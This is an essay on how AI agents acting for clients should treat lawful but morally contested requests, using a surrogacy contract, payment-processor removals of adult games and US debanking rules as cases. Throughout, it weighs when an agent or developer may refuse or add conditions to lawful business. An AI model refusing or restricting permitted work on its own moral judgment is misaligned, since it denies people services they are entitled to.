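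The boundary is less sharp than Berlin suggested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* notes that if nobody can rationally resolve a conflict between two values, Berlin may have conceded something to the relativist. But even when two values can't be ranked in general, one option can be clearly better than another. A contract that gives the surrogate her own lawyer is better than one that doesn't, and Lena and most of her neighbours could agree on that.

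Uncertainty about which moral view is true is different again. Suppose an agent is 80% confident that Lena's contract is acceptable, in which case signing does 10 units of good, and 20% confident that it is a grave wrong worth −60. The expected value of signing is

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4,

so it should decline. At 95% confidence the answer is 9.5 − 3 = 6.5, and it should sign. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, points out that this kind of method doesn't settle disagreements between people, because others may reasonably start from different probabilities. A pluralist may have no such doubt. Someone can be certain that both Lena and her neighbours are defending real values and still not know which should give way.

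A politically neutral institution serves people with different beliefs by justifying its rules without relying on any controversial religious or philosophical doctrine. The political philosopher John Rawls, whom Gabriel quotes, wanted a public conception of justice to be "political, not metaphysical" in this sense. Neutrality applies to the reasons for a rule and can't extend to all its effects, since either Lena or her neighbours will dislike what the agent does. A neutral developer couldn't even cite Berlin's pluralism to justify a rule, because many religious people and philosophers reject it.

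### Why disagreement does not favour local custom

Moral disagreement between societies does not by itself show that an agent should follow the customs of the place it is working in. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the fact that societies disagree implies nothing about how anyone should treat the people they disagree with. Relativism doesn't supply the missing premise, because if all moral truths are relative, "people ought to be tolerant" may be true in one society and false in another, and an intolerant society would be making no mistake by its own standards.

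The philosopher David Wong proposed a premise that might work: we should not interfere with people unless we could justify the interference to them if they were rational and well informed. If relativism is true, a country that prizes free speech may be unable to justify interfering with one that restricts its press for the good of the community, because its reasons rest on values the other country doesn't share. But Wong's principle supports Lena more than her neighbours, because an agent that declined out of respect for local custom would be acting on a value she rejects. Declining to help is milder than interfering, since she can look elsewhere, but the principle gives an agent no reason to side with the majority against her.

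Wong later argued that any adequate morality must include "accommodation", a commitment to peaceful relations, compromise and learning from people we disagree with. He derives this from the universal claim that every morality has to promote cooperation, rather than from relativism.

Berlin thought that toleration follows from pluralism, at least where value systems can respect one another. That doesn't settle whom the agent should tolerate. Lena lives in the same country as the 70% but is one of the other 30%, so an agent that defers to the majority overrides her. She may also belong to both a church that condemns surrogacy and a patients' group that campaigns for it, in which case her culture has no single view for the agent to follow.

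Facts about a place can matter even if its customs have no special authority. The encyclopedia gives the example of a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results and thinks polygamy is right in a society where it has good effects and wrong in one where it has bad effects. Both judgments could be true for everyone. Similarly, the contract could be wrong if no court in the surrogate's country would enforce her right to medical care, even if everybody there approved of it. An agent should therefore check a country's courts and hospitals before it checks public opinion there.

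### Agreement on rules for different reasons

In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls looked for a way to justify shared rules without requiring people to settle their deepest disagreements. He started from the premise that free people will go on holding different reasonable doctrines. *Artificial Persons* (2026) quotes him asking how "a just and stable society of free and equal citizens" is possible when religion and philosophy divide them so deeply. His answer was an overlapping consensus, in which people with different doctrines endorse the same principles, each for their own reasons.

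A Christian, a utilitarian and a libertarian could all support the rule that no woman should sign a surrogacy contract she can't understand, without accepting each other's reasons. The Christian might support it out of respect for human dignity, the utilitarian because misinformed women get hurt, and the libertarian because consent requires understanding.

Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI developer DeepMind, applied this idea to AI. He thinks the main task is to find principles that people with different beliefs can regard as fair, rather than to discover the true morality and build it into machines. Even someone who had discovered the true morality probably couldn't convince everyone else by evidence and reasoning alone, so a powerful AI that followed it would impose one group's values on the rest. Gabriel describes three ways to find fair principles.

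One approach is to start from human rights, which people already support for different reasons. Some think human life is sacred, some think rights are part of a contract between citizen and state, and others think rights work well in practice. Scholars have found justifications for them in African, Islamic, Confucian and Western thought. But the rights with the widest support are mostly negative ones, such as protection from violence, and they leave many questions unanswered. They would rule out a clause that forced surgery on the surrogate, but Lena's agent couldn't use them to work out a fair fee. Human rights also mainly govern what states may do to people, and Gabriel admits that it is unclear how they apply to an AI.

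Another is Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe and would forbid actions that benefit nobody. They might also insist that AI help the worst off. Someone who could turn out to be Lena, the surrogate, the child or a disapproving neighbour would surely want protections for the surrogate. They would probably also allow the contract, because the neighbour loses much less from it than Lena loses from a refusal. A committed opponent of surrogacy will object to the reason for allowing it, which counts the neighbour's discomfort but not the wrong the neighbour believes is being done.

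The remaining route is to combine people's views by voting or deliberation. Gabriel warns that social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, has found serious obstacles to this. The oldest is easy to reproduce with surrogacy. Suppose three groups of equal size vote on how agents should treat requests like Lena's:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free traders | sign freely | sign with safeguards | decline |
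| Reformers | sign with safeguards | decline | sign freely |
| Opponents | decline | sign freely | sign with safeguards |

The opponents rank safeguards last because they fear these would make a wrongful trade respectable. Two of the three groups prefer safeguards to declining, two prefer declining to signing freely, and two prefer signing freely to safeguards. Whichever policy wins, a majority would prefer another. Voting can still give a decision legitimacy, as Gabriel says, but here the result would depend on the order in which people voted on the options.

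Gabriel thought that talk of a global consensus on AI might be premature. He cites a 2019 review by Jobin and colleagues of 84 sets of AI principles, which converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But the meanings of these terms varied between documents. Companies had written the largest share, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America had little part in the debate. Daniel Bashir makes a related criticism of Gabriel's framework, which starts from liberal-democratic ideas. One of these is that people are free and equal, which a defender of a traditional hierarchy might not accept.

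In the talk abstract *A Matter of Principle*, Gabriel (2025) places more weight on fair processes and on justifying an AI's behaviour to the people it affects. This works better in cases like Lena's because it gives standing to the surrogate, who didn't choose the agent and can't instruct it. But it doesn't settle whether the contract "affects" the neighbours. That depends on whether their disapproval counts as a harm, and people who accept the same process may still disagree about that.

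### Pluralistic answers and single actions

Computer scientists have tried to turn pluralism into something they can build and measure. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways in which a model can be pluralistic:

- an Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question;
- a steerably pluralistic model can answer faithfully from whatever perspective someone specifies;
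- a distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population would give it.

If Lena asked whether surrogacy is wrong, the first kind of model could lay out the main views. But she has asked the agent to sign a contract, and it can't both sign and decline. A distributionally pluralistic agent would do even worse. If it matched opinion in her country, it would decline about 70% of identical requests and sign the rest, so a couple's prospects of having a child would depend on luck. Sorensen and colleagues don't recommend this, because they consider such randomness undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control.

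Steerable pluralism suits agents best, and Sorensen and colleagues suggest it for them, but someone still has to decide whose perspective to steer towards. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a popular use of steering is to fit a model to a particular culture. In Lena's case, that would mean steering towards the views of the 70%, while steering towards her own views would give the opposite result. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that broad labels can reduce people to stereotypes, and that someone must decide which perspectives to rule out.

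An agent that relies on its default judgment isn't neutral, and that judgment might not match the opinion of any country. Sorensen and colleagues compared several models' answers to opinion questions with those of real populations, before and after the training that makes models helpful and safe. On their measure, a distance of 0 means that a model gives each answer as often as the population does. For the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, training increased the distance from American opinion from 0.37 to 0.53 and from Japanese opinion from 0.40 to 0.55. Developers have since replaced these models, but the result shows that training can move a model away from the opinions of two different publics at once.

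*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) criticizes the effort to make a model's outputs more varied. It argues that pluralism requires real conflicts of value to be visible when people deliberate, and that a model fails to show them if it only repeats a user's opinion. An agent could respect Lena's choice and still fail in this way if it assured her that no reasonable person objects to surrogacy.

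### Norms that change with the setting

Rawls and Gabriel hope people will agree on principles, even if their reasons differ. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing ... quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) expect less agreement. They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that people with enough time, information and reasoning ability would end up sharing one ethics. They think societies hold together through practical arrangements such as courts, legislatures and habits of compromise, which work even when people's values remain very different.

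On this account, an AI should aim to behave appropriately for its setting. A mildly offensive joke may be fine from a program that helps comedians and unacceptable from one that gives technical support, even if both run on the same model. Leibo and colleagues recommend four design principles:

- give systems rich information about their surroundings;
- let communities shape the norms of the systems they use;
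- let systems keep learning from approval and disapproval;
- spread authority among users, app makers, platforms and regulators.

The developer of the underlying model would maintain basic safety limits. A fertility charity could then offer an agent that arranges surrogacy, and a church could offer one that doesn't. Lena could choose the charity's agent, and a neighbour who shares the church's view could choose the other. This works well when people can pick their agent, but less well when both of them use the same shopping app, because someone then has to decide which community the app belongs to.

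In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Leibo and colleagues argue that communities' norms are often arbitrary. People can rarely tell from inside their own culture which rules are essential to cooperation and which are "silly," they write, because breaking either kind brings the same punishment. An agent should therefore be slow to dismiss a custom it can't explain, but it also shouldn't treat strong disapproval as a sign that something important is at stake.

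Critics may suspect relativism, but Leibo and colleagues reply that they are being pragmatic about conflict. Norms vary, but researchers can rigorously study which mechanisms let people live together, and communities can defend some limits, such as the condemnation of war crimes, because those limits protect coexistence. This reasoning doesn't protect surrogates enough. If surrogates are poor and scattered, a market that treats them badly could be stable because they can't cause much trouble. That market would still be wrong because of what it does to them, even if it never led to conflict.

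Leibo and colleagues also largely give up the distinction between fact and opinion, arguing that even standards of evidence vary between cultures. An agent can't go that far. Whether a surrogate will have a doctor after the birth is a fact that doesn't depend on which community is asking.

### Six rules for Lena's contract

Suppose now that Lena's agent has found a willing surrogate. The clinic's draft contract doesn't give her a lawyer of her own, and her medical cover ends on the day of the birth. Both terms are lawful. Lena has asked for a good clinic and a reasonable price, and hasn't thought about either term. Six possible rules give these verdicts:

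| Rule | Verdict | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| law only | sign the draft | the contract is lawful in both countries |
| the principal's own values | sign the draft | Lena approves of surrogacy and has set no other limits |
| the principal's national majority | decline | 70% of people in Lena's country condemn surrogacy |
| the strictest standard of any party | decline | one party's country condemns it |
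| the developer's values | sign or decline | whatever the developer has decided about surrogacy |
| a shared minimum, with deference above it | seek better terms, then sign; otherwise decline | whether the surrogate has adequate protection |

**Law only.** The best argument for following the law alone is that legislatures exist to settle disagreements like the one between Lena and her neighbours. If the 70% want to stop people from hiring surrogates, they can ask their representatives for a ban. An agent that refused on their behalf would give them something they hadn't won by voting. But a lawful contract can still have bad terms, and an agent that followed only the law would sign away the surrogate's medical care because no statute required it. The rule's results also depend on who makes the laws. Gabriel calls it a naive form of relativism to suppose that whoever governs a territory gains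 the right to decide how AI is used there.

Applying the principal's own values respects Lena's choice, and it is right for limits she sets herself, such as refusing to use a clinic she considers dishonest. It treats the surrogate much less well, because her protection then depends on how scrupulous Lena is. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) notes that AI agents often represent several parties, and its authors argue elsewhere that no single system can be fairly aligned with all of them. But Lena's agent can avoid harming the surrogate without representing her equally, just as a human broker can work for the buyer and still decline to exploit the seller. Lena's silence about the surrogate's medical cover is also weak evidence of what she values. She would probably agree to pay for a few months of it if somebody mentioned it.

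**The principal's national majority.** This rule puts minorities within a culture most at risk. If 3 million of the 10 million adults in Lena's country don't condemn surrogacy, an agent that followed the majority would refuse all 3 million a lawful service. Using the country as the relevant group is also arbitrary. If only 40% of adults in the capital, where Lena lives, condemn surrogacy, an agent that followed the city's majority instead would let her sign.

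Defenders of the rule may answer that a community should be able to keep its way of life, and that outsiders' software can erode that way of life. This is a serious concern for a small community whose members all use a foreign company's agents. But this community has left surrogacy lawful, and its members can choose not to hire surrogates. The rule would also prevent agents from helping people who are ahead of their time. Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to current morality, because earlier generations accepted serious injustices. Where a majority saw nothing wrong with ending a surrogate's medical care at birth, the rule would give the agent no reason to object.

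**The strictest standard of any party.** This looks like the cautious choice, but it gives a veto to whoever is most easily offended. Lena, the surrogate, the clinic, the deploying business and the developer may be in five different countries. If there is a 20% chance that most people in any one of them condemn a given transaction, and these chances are independent, the probability that at least one country condemns it is

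1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67.

Neighbouring countries tend to share opinions, so the real figure would be lower. It could still only rise as an agent dealt with more places. Leibo and colleagues describe the same effect in conversation, where developers who don't know the setting choose defaults bland enough for "the least forgiving setting".

Strict standards can also contradict each other. One country may condemn paying a surrogate as degrading to pregnancy, and another may condemn not paying her as exploitation. The agent can satisfy both only by declining, and a third country might condemn it for denying help to an infertile woman. The rule is right that nobody should have to take part against their own conscience. The clinic and the surrogate can refuse on those grounds, but Lena's neighbours have nothing to refuse because they aren't part of the contract.

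**The developer's values.** A developer bears some responsibility for what its agents do, so its values should count for something, but they are often hard to identify. Many developers train models partly on the judgments of annotators, who compare pairs of answers using written principles. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) likens these annotators to judges, because they must decide which principle matters more when two conflict, and finds that their decisions get too little scrutiny. Judges usually have to give reasons and can be overruled on appeal, whereas Lena may be subject to a pattern of preferences that no one at the company chose or wrote down.

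A clear written rule would solve that problem, but it wouldn't settle who has the authority to set the rule. MINT Research's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) summarizes Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov's argument that crowdsourced values, training on human feedback and written constitutions for AI all fail to give a morally controversial output enough justification or political legitimacy. Their criticism is strong against a developer that claims to have found the right answer for everyone, but weaker against one that says only that its own staff won't help with surrogacy. But the second developer has given Lena no reason to think that surrogacy is wrong.

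Under a rule of **a shared minimum with deference above it**, the agent insists on a few protections that people with very different values could accept, and otherwise follows Lena's choices within the law. It would ask the clinic to pay for an independent lawyer and to extend the surrogate's medical cover, or offer to have Lena pay if she agreed. If nobody would provide these protections, the agent would decline. This is the only one of the six rules that reliably responds to the defects in the contract, and it doesn't let the neighbours block the transaction.

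Its weakness is that somebody has to write the minimum. *Against Coercion* (2026) points out that not even experts in ethics and law would all accept any one list of values. A minimum needs less agreement than a complete list, but Leibo and colleagues deny that it can be neutral. They borrow Michael Walzer's distinction between "thick" morality, a particular community's detailed way of life, and "thin" morality, the general principles that supposedly apply everywhere. In their view, designers who try to write thin principles always bring in parts of their own thick morality. For instance, a lawyer in San Francisco will find it obvious that the surrogate must give her individual consent, but this requirement will seem strange in a community where families make such decisions together.

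Probably no minimum moral standard is neutral, but that doesn't make every minimum equally partisan. In a surrogacy agreement, the surrogate will undergo the pregnancy whoever makes the decision, so a rule that lets her relatives consent for her leaves out the person with the most at stake. A family that decides together can still do so under a rule that also requires her agreement.

The neighbours might also say that the minimum should forbid anyone to rent out a pregnancy, and that leaving this ban out takes Lena's side. It does take her side, but many reasonable people reject the ban, so it can't be part of an overlapping consensus. Most people on either side would want a surrogate to have a doctor. Even that agreement has limits, since the opponents in the vote above would rather have no safeguards than see surrogacy become respectable. The rule has to override their preference, and its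 supporters should admit that.

Agreement on the wording still wouldn't tell the agent what to do in every case. Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that general principles rarely determine how they should be applied, and cites evidence that the principles used to train models often conflict or fail to favour either answer. Suppose the minimum requires that a surrogate be free to refuse. If the fee equals five years of her wages, one reader will say that she isn't free to refuse and another that she simply has an excellent offer. Laws and professional codes have the same problem, and courts deal with it by deciding hard cases and publishing the results. A developer could do the same, so that critics could see how it interprets its rule.

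Who decides those hard cases matters as much as who drafts the rule. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) observes that people disagree about morality and about how to settle moral disagreements, so no choice of drafters will satisfy everyone, but some choices are better than others. Gabriel's test, that principles be justifiable to the people they affect, is a reason to include former surrogates from the countries where agents will sign contracts. They would know whether six weeks of medical cover after a birth is enough, while Lena's neighbours and the developer's staff probably would not.

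## What happens when a widely used intermediary refuses lawful business

If one surrogacy broker turns a client away on moral grounds, the client can call another. Suppose ten brokers work in her country, and each independently has a 30% chance of refusing such contracts. The probability that all ten refuse is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. Now suppose all ten use agents built on the same model, and there is a 30% chance that its developer forbids surrogacy contracts. The probability that all ten refuse is then 30%. The average number of refusals is three in both cases, but when the brokers share a model, either all of them refuse or none do.

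Competition between developers reduces this risk. If three developers each have a 30% chance of refusing and decide independently, the chance that all of them refuse is 2.7%. But their decisions are unlikely to be independent, because they face the same campaigners and read each other's policies.

A developer's rule can therefore work like a ban that nobody voted for. Californians voted to ban horsemeat, but their ban applies only in California, and later voters can repeal it. If a developer told its agents not to book restaurants that serve horse, the rule would also apply in Paris, and Parisians would have no elected representative to complain to about it. The rule would still be milder than a legal ban because diners could phone the restaurant themselves, but the difference would shrink if people found it harder to do without the intermediary.

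### Payment companies and adult games

In July 2025, two online game stores that carried sexually explicit games found that they could not do without their intermediaries. Valve's Steam is the dominant store for PC games, and itch.io is a smaller one for independent developers.

Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against the sexualization of girls and the objectification of women, objected in particular to *No Mercy*, a game about sexual violence. On July 11, it published a letter urging PayPal, Visa, Mastercard and three other payment companies to stop processing payments for platforms that hosted games about rape, incest or child sexual abuse. The group counted "hundreds" of rape and incest games from user-added tags. According to 404 Media's *The Anti-Porn Crusade That Censored Steam and Itch.io Started 30 Years Ago*, the letter's co-signers did not respond when asked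 whether they had tried to verify the claim.

Steam changed its guidelines on July 15. Know Your Meme's *What's Wrong With Steam And Itch.io's Payment Processor Updates* quotes the new rule, which bars content that "may violate the rules and standards" of Steam's payment processors, card networks, banks or internet providers, particularly "certain kinds of adult only content". The rule referred to other companies' standards without stating them, so a game's author could not tell from its wording what was forbidden. Most of the games in a widely shared list of removals had incest themes.

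Later that month, itch.io hid all its adult content from search and browsing. Its founder, Leaf Corcoran, named Collective Shout's campaign as the cause. GamingOnLinux's *Game store itch.io has deindexed adult content due to payment processor scrutiny* (2025) reports that creators got no warning and that the store began an audit that would remove some games permanently. Gamepressure's *itch.io forced to „deindex” NSFW games after pressure from payment processors* quotes the store's explanation that processing payments is "critical for every creator on our platform". Creators who sold no adult content could also have lost their income if the store had kept selling explicit games.

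The removals went far beyond *No Mercy*. GamesRadar's *It might be porn games now, but they won't stop there* criticized them for hitting seemingly anything tagged as adult. A store in a hurry will hide too much, because keeping a forbidden game could leave it unable to take payments at all, while hiding a harmless one loses only a few sales.

The companies disagreed about who was responsible. Mastercard stated in August that it allows all lawful purchases on its network and requires merchants to have controls against unlawful ones. Valve replied that payment processors had cited Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7 and the risk to Mastercard's brand, according to GamingOnLinux's *Mastercard release a statement about game stores, payment processors and adult content* (2025). Both accounts could be true if Mastercard never asked for a game's removal but processors that depend on it applied its rule cautiously.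 Developers whose games were removed could not easily find out who had made the decision.

By then, itch.io was listing free adult games again. Free games don't need a payment processor, so their return did not show that the processors had changed their minds.

AI agents depend on a similar chain of companies. If a model developer's policy warned against "exploitative reproductive services" without defining the phrase, a shopping app that feared losing access to the model might block every surrogacy clinic, even though the developer had not banned surrogacy.

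### The fair banking order

Meanwhile, the US federal government was acting against similar refusals by banks. President Trump signed the executive order *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans* (Federal Register, 2025) on August 7, 2025. It condemns "debanking", which means denying or restricting a customer's access to financial services, when it is based on political or religious beliefs, or on lawful business activities that the provider "disagrees with or disfavors for political reasons". A bank that turned away a pornography studio because the bank's directors thought pornography immoral could argue that its reasons were not political and so fell outside the order.

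The order gave regulators 180 days to remove "reputation risk" from their guidance, meaning the risk that the public will think badly of a bank because of its customers. It also gave them 120 days to identify institutions with debanking policies, and required the Small Business Administration to tell its lenders to find and reinstate certain customers they had wrongly turned away. The order gives those customers no new right to sue.

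Regulators have since mostly restricted their own conduct rather than banks'. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted a joint rule that took effect on June 9, 2026. It forbids them to criticize a bank over reputation risk, or to press it to drop customers because of their views or solely because their lawful business is politically unpopular. Some commenters wanted the agencies to also stop banks from choosing to drop such customers, but the agencies replied in the Federal Register (2026) that their rule "does not compel or restrict any actions by financial institutions". The Federal Reserve proposed a similar rule for itself in February, and in June all three regulators removed the term "reputation risk" from their joint guidance, as reported in Goodwin's *FDIC, OCC, and Federal Reserve Announce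 Removal of Reputation Risk* (2026).

The agencies admitted that their examiners could not predict which customers would damage a bank's standing. The OCC also found that its reputation ratings did not help forecast bank failures once it accounted for the ordinary financial ratings. These findings are good evidence against having officials guess at public opinion, but weaker evidence that reputation doesn't matter to a bank, since a bank can lose customers without failing. Experts interviewed for Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump's fingerprints on OCC's 'debanking' report* (2026) called reputational risk very real.

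The OCC also investigated the nine largest banks it supervises. In December 2025 it reported preliminary findings that the banks had restricted sectors including tobacco, payday lending and adult entertainment, often by requiring extra review (regreport.info, *OCC says 9 biggest supervised banks engaged in 'debanking'; more to come*, 2025). Adam Levitin, a law professor quoted by Banking Dive, answered that the OCC had found no denials of service and that the banks' conduct was "100% legal".

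The full report, published in October 2026, did describe denials. *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics* (Brown, 2026) reports that PNC declined a line of credit to a media company after employees raised concerns about its conservative owners. Capital One turned down organizations supporting abortion rights and a gun rights group. JPMorgan Chase employees edited internal records to remove references to the politics of a retailer that the bank had repeatedly declined. The OCC reviewed nearly 100,000 complaints but could not determine how common such refusals were, and not every case showed that politics was the reason.

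Levitin's first point therefore no longer holds, but his second mostly does, because American banks are still largely free to choose their customers. The head of the OCC, Jonathan Gould, is considering further rules but has said "we are not forcing these banks to serve every customer" (quoted in *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies*, 2026). The order covers banks and providers of "other financial services", which might include an investing app that deploys trading agents but probably not a company that only trains the model.

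### Freedom to refuse and access to lawful services

People who defend a company's freedom to refuse point out that most customers have no right to its services. One commenter on the OCC's proposal noted that fossil fuel and digital asset businesses are not a protected class. The people who run a company may also have moral objections of their own, like the printer who declines a lawful pamphlet. Collective Shout asked payment companies to stop profiting from games about rape, and a manager who agreed would have had a better reason to refuse than squeamishness. If companies refuse different things, customers can choose one that shares their values.

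The argument for access is that refusals can favor the powerful. Another commenter warned of an "economic heckler's veto", in which a rich investor or large customer gets a lawful business cut off by calling it an embarrassment. Ordinary people who want the service have no such influence. A company may also have nothing against the customers it refuses except their views. A PNC employee wrote that the media company's owners held opinions "very contrary to PNC's beliefs/values", which have no bearing on whether they would repay a loan.

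The argument for letting an intermediary refuse lawful business gets weaker as alternatives disappear. A customer turned away by one bakery can go to dozens of others, but a store that loses the major card networks can hardly sell anything. AI developers are currently somewhere in between. Lena can still phone a clinic herself, but that would help less if clinics dealt only with agents, or if every leading developer adopted the same rule.

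Gould wants banks to judge customers on "objective, risk-based criteria". These would be better than the tastes of whoever handles the application, but an AI developer should not copy them unchanged, because they concern risks to the bank. A clinic that ends a surrogate's medical cover on the day of the birth may be a very safe borrower. An agent needs criteria that are just as easy to check but are based on harm to the people in the deal, as in the shared-minimum rule.

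### Bans that create black markets

Alvin Roth's recent book *Moral Economics* adds the practical objection that bans without enough social support tend to drive a trade underground. *Sex, drugs & surrogacy*, an account from SIEPR, Roth's institute at Stanford, describes his comparison between hiring a killer and buying drugs, both of which are illegal. The United States has about 20,000 murders a year, and hit men commit so few of them that the FBI's crime statistics don't list contract killings separately. Buying drugs also carries severe penalties, yet Roth attributes more than 100,000 deaths a year to opioid overdoses, and over 40% of federal prisoners are serving drug sentences.

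Roth explains that nobody wants to be murdered, while drug users want the drugs and don't see themselves as victims. Almost everyone supports the ban on hired killing, so anyone looking for a hit man risks asking someone who will call the police. Drug buyers and sellers both want to keep their deals secret. An underground trade has no safety rules, and people who get hurt can't easily hold anyone accountable.

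The death figures alone don't show how much harm the drug ban does, since people also die from legal drugs and nobody can observe how many would die without the ban. Roth says he is not passing moral judgment on drug laws. The comparison does show that severe penalties are not enough to end a trade that buyers and sellers both want.

This argument applies only partly to private refusals. If an agent declines Lena's contract, she can legally hire a surrogate through someone else, and a court can still enforce the contract. So people usually move to another lawful intermediary rather than to a black market. But that intermediary may be less careful, and if every reputable one refuses, people may end up with those that have no safeguards.

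Suppose 1,000 couples ask an agent for surrogates, and a careful agent makes sure that 95% of the surrogates have their own lawyer, leaving 50 without one. If the agent refuses all the couples, perhaps 400 give up and 600 use intermediaries that provide a lawyer only 40% of the time. Refusal then reduces the number of contracts from 1,000 to 600, but raises the number of surrogates without a lawyer from 50 to 360. With these invented rates, refusal would leave fewer surrogates without a lawyer only if fewer than about 83 couples went elsewhere.

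The claim that someone else would do it anyway is strong here, because the careful agent does better than its replacement. It is weaker for death bets, because an agent can't make a bet on a frail actor's death any safer for the actor. A developer should therefore ask what its agents would add to each kind of transaction before deciding that a refusal would backfire.

### Whether customers would keep choosing a constrained agent

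A developer that restricts its agents may also lose users. The obvious risk is that customers will move to a competitor with fewer restrictions. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) use a mathematical model to describe a less obvious way demand could vanish, after a restriction has at first been an advantage.

Two strangers meet to trade, and each can cooperate or cheat. In Ao and Wu's numerical example, the material payoffs to the first person are:

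| | The other cooperates | The other cheats |
|---|---|---|
| First person cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| First person cheats | 5 | 1 |

Cheating pays more whatever the other person does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. This is the prisoner's dilemma.

Some people are selfish and care only about these payoffs. Others are conditional cooperators, who get an extra 3 units of satisfaction when both sides cooperate. Mutual cooperation is worth 6 to them, which is more than the 5 they would get from cheating a cooperative partner. Nobody can see which type a stranger is. If *q* is the probability that the stranger will cooperate, a conditional cooperator is willing to do so when

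6*q* ≥ 5*q* + 1 × (1 − *q*), which gives *q* ≥ 1/2.

Selfish people always cheat, so without AI, cooperation is possible only if at least half the population are conditional cooperators. Below that share, everybody cheats and earns 1.

Ao and Wu then let each person choose one of two AI agents. The "moral" AI can only cooperate, while the unconstrained one can cooperate or cheat. Each side sees which agent the other has chosen before acting. Conditional cooperators will cooperate with someone who uses the moral AI, because it cannot cheat them. Selfish people never choose the moral AI, and they cheat those who do.

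Let *x* be the share of conditional cooperators in the population, and suppose it is below half and nobody uses the moral AI yet. If one of them adopts it, meeting another conditional cooperator becomes worth 6 instead of 1, a gain of 5. Meeting a selfish person becomes worth 0 instead of 1. Adopting it is worthwhile if

5*x* − (1 − *x*) > 0, which gives *x* > 1/6.

The moral AI therefore makes some cooperation possible when conditional cooperators are between a sixth and a half of the population. Without the AI, there would be none in that range.

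In Ao and Wu's model, a moral AI can undermine cooperation because selfish people gain most from it. When a third of the population are conditional cooperators, the model implies that 60% of them use the moral AI. Average material earnings then rise from 1 without AI to 1.16 for conditional cooperators and 1.80 for selfish people, who can cheat the moral AI's users. Ao and Wu assume that whichever type earns more becomes more common over time, so the share of conditional cooperators falls from a third towards a sixth, where nobody finds the moral AI worth using. Cooperation then ends, and fewer people are willing to cooperate than at the start. Without the AI, both types would have earned the same and the share would have stayed at a third.

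A right to refuse to deal can prevent this. In Ao and Wu's model, each side can walk away after seeing the other's agent, which earns more than being cheated but less than mutual cooperation. In one stable outcome, everybody uses the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. Selfish people adopt it too, because otherwise they would have no trading partners. Both types earn 3, and neither spreads at the other's expense. But the model also has stable outcomes in which selfish people still earn more, and it doesn't predict which outcome a society would reach.

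Ao and Wu's model is about cheating, not repugnance. Lena and her surrogate both want their contract, so an agent that refuses to arrange it doesn't protect either of them from being cheated by the other. The obvious prediction, that customers who want a surrogate will use another agent, is more relevant to that kind of refusal. The model applies better to how an agent bargains. For example, a kidney seller might prefer an agent known to be unable to hide medical risks. The refusal that helps in the model is also a refusal to deal with unconstrained agents, whatever they are trading. Ao and Wu don't test their assumption that people's moral preferences follow their earnings, which might take generations if it happens at all.

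### Whether models change their users' morals

Models may change people's moral views more directly, by talking to them. For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two versions of GPT-4o. One argued from moral rules, such as never intentionally sacrificing a person, and the other argued for whatever produced the most overall well-being.

In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later, each discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two models and then judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged them once more without the model. The researchers used a method that scores a person's leaning towards rules separately from their leaning towards good results, so one can rise without the other falling.

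Each model strengthened the leaning it argued for and left the other roughly unchanged. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their leaning towards rules and by 0.98 in their leaning towards results. Two weeks later, more than half of each difference remained (0.53 and 0.73). In a second experiment, the shifts also carried over to people's opinions on contested social policies.

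These effects are large for conversations that averaged two or three exchanges per dilemma. But the first experiment tested people on the dilemmas they had discussed, so some may have remembered particular arguments without changing their general outlook. The models were also designed to argue for one side. An agent that buys concert tickets rarely discusses morality, and Lyu and colleagues did not test agents that refuse purchases.

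An agent's refusals matter more if it explains them. Suppose a developer forbids its agents to arrange surrogacy contracts, and they tell millions of people that surrogacy exploits women. If opposition to surrogacy then rose from 45% to 55% in a country where most people use these agents, the developer could no longer treat that majority as independent support for its rule. An agent that said only "this company's agents don't arrange surrogacy contracts" would give its users less reason to change their minds.

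## When an agent should comply, ask, disclose or refuse

An agent whose developer forbids surrogacy contracts can refuse by saying so in one sentence. Few lawful requests call for refusal. When simply complying seems wrong, an agent can instead tell the principal a relevant fact and then proceed, ask a question and wait for the answer, or do the preparatory work and leave the final step to the principal.

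### Five responses and what they cost

Suppose again that Lena wants to hire a surrogate abroad, and that the clinic's draft contract ends the surrogate's medical cover on the day of the birth.

| Response | What the agent does | Cost to Lena | Effect on the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| comply | signs the draft | none now, perhaps regret later | loses her cover at the birth |
| disclose, then comply | mentions when the cover ends, then signs unless Lena objects | a minute's reading | gains only if Lena reacts |
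| ask first | asks whether Lena will pay for longer cover, and waits | a delay, and perhaps money | gains if Lena agrees |
| hand back the final step | negotiates, then leaves the signature to Lena | a longer delay, and the offer may lapse | gains only if Lena reads the contract more closely |
| decline openly | says that it won't arrange the contract | has to find another agent or clinic | loses the fee, or deals with a less careful intermediary |

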